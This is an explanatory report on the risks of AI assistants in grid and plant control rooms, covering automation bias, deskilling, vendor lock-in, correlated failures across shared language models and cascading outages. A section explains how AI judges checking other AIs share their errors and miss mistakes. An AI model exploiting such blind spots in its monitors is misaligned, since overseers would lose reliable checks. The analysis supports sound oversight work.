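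AI suppliers may delete their part of the record too soon. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for usage policy violations or where the law required it. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. These limits protect privacy, but NERC allows 120 days to investigate a breaker operation, and a supplier's record could be gone long before that period ends. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, which would cover most control rooms.

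Even a complete log is better evidence of what was done than of why. When a breaker closes, the switching system, the relay and a disturbance recorder can each record it independently, and an auditor can compare their records. The assistant's written reasons may leave out what influenced it. The operator's reasons are recorded only if she writes them down, and during a storm she will probably write only "as recommended", even if the form requires a reason.

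A company could learn more about the operator's reasons by asking her to enter her intended action before it shows her the recommendation. If she enters "wait" and then closes the breaker, the log shows roughly what she would have done without the recommendation for that one alarm. But committing to an answer first may make her think harder or stick to that answer. It also takes seconds that she may not have in an emergency like the storm, so it would suit routine alarms and training sessions better.

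## What happens when operators come to depend on the system?

The operator in the invented storm accepted the assistant's recommendation while dealing with many alarms at once. If the assistant had been right for months, she had good reason to trust it, and checking every recommendation from scratch would have used up the time it saved. This reliance builds gradually. Operators check less, then lose practice at working without the tool, and eventually their employer may not have the staff or procedures to run the grid without it.

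### Less attention to each recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or overlook problems it doesn't flag, because of too little independent checking. An operator who closes a breaker because an AI assistant wrongly recommends it makes an error of commission. If the assistant leaves an overheating transformer out of its summary and she never checks it herself, she makes an error of omission.

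*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simulated flight task in which some participants had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment that measured how often people abandon their own answer for a wrong one. The experiment compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 young adults from nine countries who had attended university. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

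In the easier rounds, where participants could check the features themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Training may explain the cadets' lower rate, but they also knew more about AI and took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The experiment did not measure errors of omission.

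Experts doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias than these figures suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had little reason to check carefully.

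The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A control room could easily create the same problem if operators can accept a recommendation with one click but must write an explanation to reject it.

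It is less clear which operators are most at risk. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes research on inexperience, mental workload and time pressure as inconclusive. A company therefore can't assume that its experienced operators are safe or that the problem appears only in emergencies.

There is little direct evidence from power grids. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to test how grid operators use AI advice, combining heart-rate measurements, questionnaires and scores for the operator's actions. It reports results from one pilot participant.

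### Why a more accurate system can let more errors through

People tend to check a system less when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Suppose the grid operator's assistant makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and the vendor then releases a version that is wrong half as often. (All the figures are invented.)

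| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 2%, or 200 | 1%, or 100 |
| Share of errors that operators catch | 80% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 160 | 50 |
| **Errors that get through** | **40** | **50** |

If N is the number of recommendations, e the share that are wrong and c the share of errors that operators catch, then

errors that get through = N × e × (1 − c).

The new version halves the error rate, but the share of errors that operators miss rises from 20% to 50%, so more errors get through. Operators would have had to catch more than 60% of the new version's errors for fewer to get through than before.

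The research supports the direction of this change but not its size. If operators still caught 70% of the 100 errors, only 30 would get through and the new version would be safer. The company can't tell which has happened from the vendor's accuracy figure, because that figure describes the assistant alone. The company also has to measure how many errors its staff catch, and repeat this after each major update.

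### When a person and an AI do better together

AI advice can reduce human error as well as cause it. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a decision aid to identify the right procedure for faults at a nuclear plant. The aid cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%. Abbas and colleagues also tested 47 people in a simulated chemical plant, and report that AI support lowered perceived workload and improved awareness of what the plant was doing.

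Such results may not carry over to experienced staff. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a similar simulated plant with four groups of 23 people, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. Students have more to gain from a tool that finds the right procedure than experienced operators do, and a short experiment ends before they can become dependent on it.

People can also cause harm by rejecting good advice. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The researchers' experiment is less informative. They classify about 45% of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice, but the number of trials suggests that this figure includes trials in which the person's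 first answer was already right and there was nothing to change.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues for comparing a human-AI team with the AI alone, as well as with people working alone. Suppose that the operators reviewing the 10,000 recommendations also reject 1% of the correct ones. With the old version, that adds 98 mistakes to the 40 errors they miss, for a total of 138. The assistant alone would have made 200, so the operators help. With the new version, the team makes 149 mistakes, more than the 100 the assistant would have made alone.

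The operators improve on the AI only if they catch more wrong recommendations than they reject right ones:

c × e > r × (1 − e),

where r is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. With the new version, r has to stay below about 0.5%. The comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is often wrong in a control room. Rejecting good advice may only delay a switching action by a few minutes, while accepting bad advice may black out a town. Human review can be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of mistakes.

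People are most useful when they know something the AI doesn't, or can easily check its advice. An operator who has just spoken to a repair crew may know that a line is unsafe before any sensor shows it. She can also test a switching plan in a simulation, as the eGridGPT design allows. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, suggests a similar division of work for software failures. Palcuie finds AI extremely good at searching logs but still poor at telling a cause from a coincidence.

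### Skills that fade without practice

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about process plants and aircraft, describes the problem of skill. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, but they leave people to do whatever they could not automate. That usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

People are badly suited to both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. If the machine makes decisions faster than its operator can, or from more information, the operator can't check each one and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. When the operator has to take over, the plant is probably already behaving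 abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice than before.

Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned while running it by hand. Their successors may never learn those skills. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

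Her argument came from observation and reasoning, and direct measurements of skill loss from AI are recent and few. The best known is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, then used it for only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

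The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The drop remained statistically significant after adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found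 no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The less experienced doctors found more while using AI, and afterwards did about as well as before the AI period.

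The two results may be compatible. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when Pedersen and colleagues tested them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is gone. This would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up the tool, but less so for a control room. If the grid operator's AI assistant fails during a storm, staff have to work without it immediately, before their habits have readjusted.

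Both studies concern doctors looking for growths on a screen, so neither provides an estimate for people who run a grid or a waterworks. But given their results, it is unsafe to assume that long experience protects a skill. They offer little evidence on Bainbridge's worry about newcomers, and another, small study suggests that AI can help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the independent work of six doctors and reports better results after training with AI.

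### When a company cannot go back

A company can become dependent even if each of its operators is careful. Suppose the grid operator, pleased with the assistant's first two years, reduces its night shift from three people to two. The engineer who maintained the manual switching plans retires, and nobody updates the plans when the company rebuilds a substation. None of these changes looks like a decision about AI safety, but together they leave the company unable to handle a bad storm without the assistant, even though its emergency plan still lists manual operation as the fallback.

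The vendor then announces that in six months it will replace the language model the assistant runs on, because the model's developer is withdrawing it. AI companies often withdraw models within a few years of release, long before an operator would normally replace its control equipment. The new model may be better on average but worse at handling this company's unusual substations. Testing it properly would take staff time that the company no longer has.

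The company could look for another supplier, but leaving has become expensive. The vendor has matched thousands of alarm names to its own system, holds two years of logs in its own format and has adjusted the assistant to the company's procedures. This is vendor lock-in, where switching suppliers is too costly or slow to be practical. Ordinary control equipment creates it too, but an AI service adds the risk that the supplier changes or withdraws the product while the customer is still using it.

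Lock-in also weakens the operator's position in an audit. An operator that could switch vendors might be able to insist on access to old model versions and complete logs, but without that option it has to accept whatever access the vendor offers.

### What an auditor loses

To judge whether the assistant's advice was sound, an auditor needs an independent comparison, and the obvious one is what a competent operator would have done without it. Once every operator in the company has learned the job with the assistant, their judgement is no longer fully independent of it. An expert may agree with a recommendation because it was right, or because they learned the same mistake from the assistant.

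Control-room decisions make this worse because they often have no single correct answer. Wenskovitch and colleagues note that there is more than one way to prevent an overload, so they scored operators on how long they took, how much they changed and how far the grid remained outside its limits. An auditor can calculate such scores from records and a simulation, but only someone who knows how to make these plans can judge whether a slower, more cautious one would have been wiser.

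The approval log is little help in telling whether operators check the assistant's recommendations. The new version is wrong about 1% of the time, so an operator who catches half of the errors and never rejects correct advice accepts 99.5% of recommendations, while one who approves everything without reading it accepts 100%. That difference could easily disappear in a month when the assistant makes fewer errors than usual.

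Accuracy figures can become unreliable when operators check recommendations less. For example, an assistant might make 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and operators might catch only 50 of the errors. If the vendor counts every accepted recommendation as correct, it will report 99.5% accuracy when the real accuracy is 99%. The reported figure rises as operators check less. If the vendor also uses accepted recommendations to train the next version, that version may learn to repeat the errors that operators missed.

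The slides on a grid control-room assistant in *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) state that the "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI". This gives the operator authority but doesn't establish that the operator can still reach a different decision from the AI's. Any rule requiring human oversight assumes that the operator can.

### Testing the remedies

An auditor would benefit if operators entered their own judgement before seeing the advice, as suggested earlier for routine alarms. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) uses this order to count correct answers that became wrong after people saw AI advice. It is less certain that asking first prevents such errors. Kahn and colleagues asked everyone to answer first, so their results don't show whether people would have followed more wrong advice if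 they had seen it before answering.

Changes to the screen have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions that prompted people to think about the AI's suggestion led them to follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. But people who were shown the AI's past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a proposed grid assistant that would warn operators early when its confidence is low. These warnings could direct attention to doubtful cases, but they would miss errors the assistant made with high confidence.

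General training in AI is not enough to keep people from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the ones who received error-free advice. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

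The same method can test control room staff. Airport security has long used a version of it: software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener afterwards that the item was a test. A grid operator could plant wrong recommendations in a training simulator, or in live service if software blocked the resulting command. If staff caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the company could estimate that they catch 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Without planted errors, if 1% of real recommendations were wrong, the company would need about 5,000 recommendations to collect 50 errors, and someone would have to identify every error.

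Errors planted to test how carefully operators check the system's recommendations need to resemble real ones, since an obviously absurd recommendation would make operators look more careful than they are. Planted errors could also make operators too suspicious, so the test should count the correct recommendations they reject as well as the errors they catch.

A cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid supports the case for practising manual operation. In December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three electricity distributors, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours by driving to substations and operating the equipment by hand. The distributors still had the people and knowledge to do this, but the case doesn't show how much practice is needed to keep that ability.

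The Polish study suggests that regular unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill. The doctors carried out nearly half of their examinations without AI after the tool arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell, although AI may not have caused the fall. Drills should therefore measure performance as well as participation, and some should begin without warning during normal work. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) makes a policy argument for substantial investment in simulation training and exercises, because crises can go beyond what the AI's designers assumed. It does not test a particular training schedule.

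A minimum staffing rule would protect against the gradual loss of operators in the invented company. US nuclear plants already need a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. For an AI-assisted control room, that minimum should be based on a drill with the assistant turned off. If two people can't handle the simulated storm, the company needs a third on shift or an automatic fallback that can act in time. Counting certificates would not show whether a shift can cope, because a certified operator may not have worked without the assistant for years.

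An exit plan prepares the company for the loss of its supplier. The company needs its logs and alarm mappings in a format that other products can read, enough notice of a model's withdrawal to test a replacement, and up-to-date manual procedures to use until the replacement is ready. It can test part of the plan by working without the assistant for a quiet weekend and recording what staff could not do. It should also find out which language model a replacement product uses, because switching vendors won't help if the new product depends on the same withdrawn model.

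## Why might backup systems and separate companies fail at the same time?

A second AI product is a poor backup if it runs on the same language model as the first, because one flaw can disable both. Such a common-mode failure can disable the main and backup systems in one plant, and it can also affect companies that share only a supplier.

Investigators can easily confuse a common-mode failure with a cascading failure. Suppose three grid operators each lose a line within ten minutes. A flawed update may have made all three of their AI assistants give the same bad advice, which would be a common-mode failure. Or the first operator's switching may have overloaded the second operator's line, and losing that line may have overloaded the third's, which would be a cascade. The outages would look much the same on a map, but the operators would have to withdraw the update to fix the common-mode failure,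 and change how load moves between their grids to fix the cascade.

Timing can help an investigator tell a cascade from failures with a shared cause. A cascade needs a link between the grids, and each failure has to come after its cause. But a sequence doesn't prove a cascade, because the update might have reached the three companies a few minutes apart. The storm might also have brought down all three lines without AI contributing. To establish a cascade, the investigator has to show that the later failures would not have happened without the earlier ones.

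### How a shared cause weakens a backup

Suppose a pump has two shutdown channels, either of which can stop it. Each channel fails once in every 1,000 times the pump needs to stop. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in every million times (1,000 × 1,000).

Safety engineers often correct this figure with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both channels, such as a flooded cabinet or the same wrong setting. If p is the chance that one channel fails, then

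chance that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |

If a tenth of failures share a cause, the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Almost all of that risk comes from the βp term, so adding a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help. The model is crude because a real shared cause may disable only some channels. The value of β is also hard to measure because joint failures are rare, and engineers often estimate it by scoring features such as separate cabling and different technology.

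### Programs written by separate people

Two copies of one program contain the same software faults, so the second copy gives no protection against them. N-version programming is meant to solve this by having separate teams write programs from the same specification and taking the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

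Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million more. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would have been expected if the failures were independent, and on two of those tests eight versions failed.

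Some of the joint failures came from the same gap in understanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point the program picks. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The mistake made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first version also failed.

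Knight and Leveson tested one small problem, and most of their programmers had little work experience. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but stressed that this did not make it useless. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately.

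Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write programs from the same specification, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

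Majority voting among three of these programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues see the drop as strong evidence for voting, but one program that failed 10,469 times accounts for much of it. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because voting doesn't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

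### Language models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses the models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
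| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models were more likely to agree on wrong answers if they came from the same company or were built on the same base model. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If a grid operator buys the two best models available, their errors may therefore be less independent than those of two mediocre models.

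Two models may choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more attractive than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures agreement against how attractive each wrong answer is. The table doesn't prove that the models learned the same mistake from shared training data. Whatever the reason, though, the two models still fail together, which is a problem for a company that needs one to back up the other.

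Later studies found similar patterns in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 among 15 small models estimating quantities, using measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. None of these studies tested grid alarms or plant data.

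Comparing models in pairs can also understate the risk that all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all the models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

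### When one AI checks another

A grid operator might use a second AI to check its assistant's recommendations before anyone sees them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI models as judges that pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

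Suppose the assistant and its reviewer are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases, and the reviewer would miss 8% of the assistant's mistakes. If they were wrong together 7.7 times as often, the reviewer would miss about 60% of them. The figure for switching advice could be very different, but you can't tell from a reviewer's overall accuracy how many of the assistant's mistakes it will catch.

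Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges made from five smaller models, each prompted in two ways, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4. An auditor who finds three AI approvals in a log should therefore not count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

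Shared mistakes also affect a vendor's test results if an AI marked the answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer as correct.

### When every company buys the most accurate tool

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that companies can be worse off collectively when each adopts the tool that is best for it. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

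Suppose the pool contains one outstanding candidate. The algorithm ranks this person first 80% of the time, and each firm's evaluator does so 60% of the time, independently of the other. Otherwise the candidate ends up far down the list and neither firm using that list hires them. (These figures are invented.)

| Choice | Each firm's chance of hiring the candidate | Chance that either firm does |
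|---|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 40% and 40% | 80% |
| Both use their own evaluators | 42% and 42% | 84% |
| One uses each | 56% with the algorithm, 36% without | 92% |

Each firm improves its own chance by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The combined result is best when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human evaluator, but the second firm would gain by switching to the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions, even if the algorithm never suddenly breaks down.

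When two neighbouring grid operators monitor the line that joins them, a warning from either may save it. If both use copies of an AI that catches 80% of faults, together they still catch 80%, while two independent methods that catch 60% each would together catch 84%. But each operator is likely to buy whichever product works best on its own grid, so both may end up with the same AI.

The loss has a limit, at least in the hiring model. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing selfishly get at least half of the best possible total value. The proof assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, and without some such assumption the loss can be unlimited. The result also concerns average value, whereas an electricity regulator may care more about the chance that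 every company fails in the same hour.

### One faulty update on millions of computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The cause was an ordinary programming fault unrelated to AI. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but these included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres.

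CrowdStrike found that the update made its software look for a 21st input value when only 20 existed. The tool that checked updates before release was also designed for 21 values, so it approved the file. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but customers' staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

The crashes were a common-mode failure, since each computer crashed because of its own copy of the file. Some of the flight cancellations over the following days were more like a cascade, because crews and aircraft were still in the wrong places after the computers worked again.

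The number of infrastructure companies that share an AI supplier is harder to estimate. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. In the same year, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied about three-quarters of the language model use that businesses bought through programming interfaces.

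In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that infrastructure increasingly depends on a handful of such companies. But market share doesn't measure how many control rooms would lose the same function on the same day. A small vendor could matter more than its market share suggests if it supplied every waterworks in one region.

### Which differences make a backup more independent

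Using different AI models reduces shared failures somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30%. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had similarly concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent correlated failures.

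Mixing strong and weak models adds independence but can reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges on one test rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another test, the mixed group was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

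A backup that uses a different method is likely to help more than one that uses a different AI model. A simulation that calculates the current on each line is unlikely to repeat a language model's misreading of a procedure, but it would still be wrong if both systems used the same outdated map of the grid. In the earlier example of the overflowing tank, a conventional, non-AI controller would also have let the tank overflow if it read the same failed level sensor. A mechanical float switch that cuts power to the pump would not depend on that sensor or on the software.

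Even when a backup uses a different method from the main system, it is hard to prove that the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. An engineer would need about three million tests without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that two systems fail together less than once in a million demands.

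Staged updates limit how many companies receive a fault before anyone notices it. Suppose a vendor with 400 customers sends a new version to four of them and waits a week. If a fault has a 10% chance of appearing at each site each day, it has a 95% chance of appearing before the other 396 customers install the new version. But if the fault appears only in the kind of storm that each site has once every two years, the chance is about 4%. Waiting another week would not help much, but the vendor could test for such faults by running the new version on data from past storms.

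Customers also need to control when they receive an update. Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to run an older version of its software, but the faulty file reached them anyway because that setting didn't cover this type of update. An operator that rents an AI model over the internet could have the same problem unless its contract lets it stay on the old version. Delaying every update is also risky, because one may contain an urgent security fix.

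### When one shared component is safer

One good channel can be safer than two weak ones. If two channels each fail once in 100 demands, and a tenth of those failures come from causes that disable both, the pair fails about once in 925 demands. A single, carefully maintained channel that fails once in 10,000 demands would be safer than that pair.

Language models show the same effect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers.

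A shared system can also learn from more experience. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a common algorithm can be at least as accurate as many separate ones if it pools information that each company would otherwise use alone. A vendor that sees alarms from 100 utilities may find a fault that each utility alone would see too rarely to recognise.

Fewer failures can do more harm if they all come at once. Suppose 100 utilities use separate products that each fail once in ten years. On average, ten utilities have a failure each year, usually at different times. If they all switch to one product that fails once in 50 years, the average falls to two utilities a year, but all 100 fail together. Utilities often lend each other repair crews after a storm, but in a shared failure none would have crews to spare. The shared product is probably better if each utility can fix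 the fault by itself in an hour, and worse if the fault needs outside help or shifts load onto neighbouring grids.

### What an auditor of one company cannot see

If two grid operators each use an AI assistant that gives dangerous advice in one storm out of 1,000, the chance that both assistants do so in the same storm could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000. Each company's records would look the same whatever the true chance was, so an auditor who examined only one company could not narrow the range, however good its logs were.

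If the vendor supplied a bill of materials, the auditor could learn the name of the underlying model, but would need other companies' bills of materials to find out who else depends on it. Those companies may treat their contracts and security arrangements as confidential. The vendor knows its own customers but not its competitors' customers. The model's developer may know which vendors pay for access without knowing which of them advise control rooms.

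Thapa and colleagues note that shared models, software and data can spread failures along paths that don't appear in models of physical dependence. Two waterworks a thousand kilometres apart may share no pipes, power lines or staff but still receive the same faulty model update on the same night.

A regulator or industry body could compare component lists and incident reports from many companies. It would also need to know what each company uses the model for, since one waterworks might use it to draft letters and another to set chlorine doses.

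## How does one local fault become a wide outage?

Cascading failures in power grids and computer networks usually spread through overload. When one line or server fails, its load shifts to the others, and some of them may be unable to carry it and fail too. AI can make this more likely, even without giving a wrong answer, by running the equipment closer to its limits.

### Five lines that share a load

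When a power line trips, its load shifts to the lines still running. If five lines can each carry 100 units and are each carrying 70, losing one raises the load on the other four to 87.5 each. Losing a second would raise the load on the remaining three to 116.7 each, so their relays would disconnect them too. If each line had started at 85 units, losing just one would have overloaded the other four.

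| Load on each line at the start | After one loss | After two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 100 |
| 70 | 87.5 | 116.7 (all trip) |
| 80 | 100 | 133.3 (all trip) |
| 85 | 106.3 (all trip) | – |

If n lines each carry a share u of their capacity and k of them trip, the rest survive only if

u ≤ 1 − k/n.

Five lines can therefore survive the loss of one if each runs at no more than 80% of capacity, and the loss of two if each runs at no more than 60%. In a real grid, however, power divides among lines according to their electrical properties, so one line may take most of the extra load. Lines can also exceed their capacity for a few minutes before they overheat, which gives operators some time to respond.

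Suppose an AI now schedules the flows, with instructions to carry as much power as possible without exceeding 100 units on any line. Over a year it raises the load on each line from 70 to 85 units, in thirty steps of half a unit. The lines deliver 21% more power, every forecast is accurate and no line exceeds its rating. When a tree then brings down one line, the other four overload and also go out of service.

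An investigator who reads the AI's log will find no wrong output. The step from 80 to 80.5 removed the protection against losing a line, but it looks just like the other 29 steps. The fault is in the instructions, which set a limit for each line but not for the group as a whole.

North American grid operators have a rule against this, known as N-1, which requires the system to withstand the loss of any single element. If engineers build the rule into the AI's instructions, the AI won't run the lines above 80. But it will probably keep them at 80, where the loss of one line leaves the others with no room for a forecast error. If staff used to run the lines at 60, the company complies with the rule both before and after the change, but it can no longer survive a second loss.

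### Two networks that need each other

A failure can also pass back and forth between two networks. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev and colleagues' *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009) presents the best-known model of this. In the model, each node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and the node is still connected to the main part of its own network.

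A later paper under the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), uses power stations and control servers as its example. When one station fails, the server it supplies loses power. Other servers that were connected through that one also fail, and the stations they control shut down, cutting power to more servers. In the example, one failed station eventually blacks out more than half the system.

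The mathematics is short if the links are random. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the first failure, k the average number of links per node, and P the share still working at the end:

one network alone: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

two interdependent networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

Here e^(−kP) is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the working part. The second formula squares the bracket because a node and its partner must both be connected. With four links per node, a single network keeps a working core until random failures have removed 75% of its nodes, while the interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39%.

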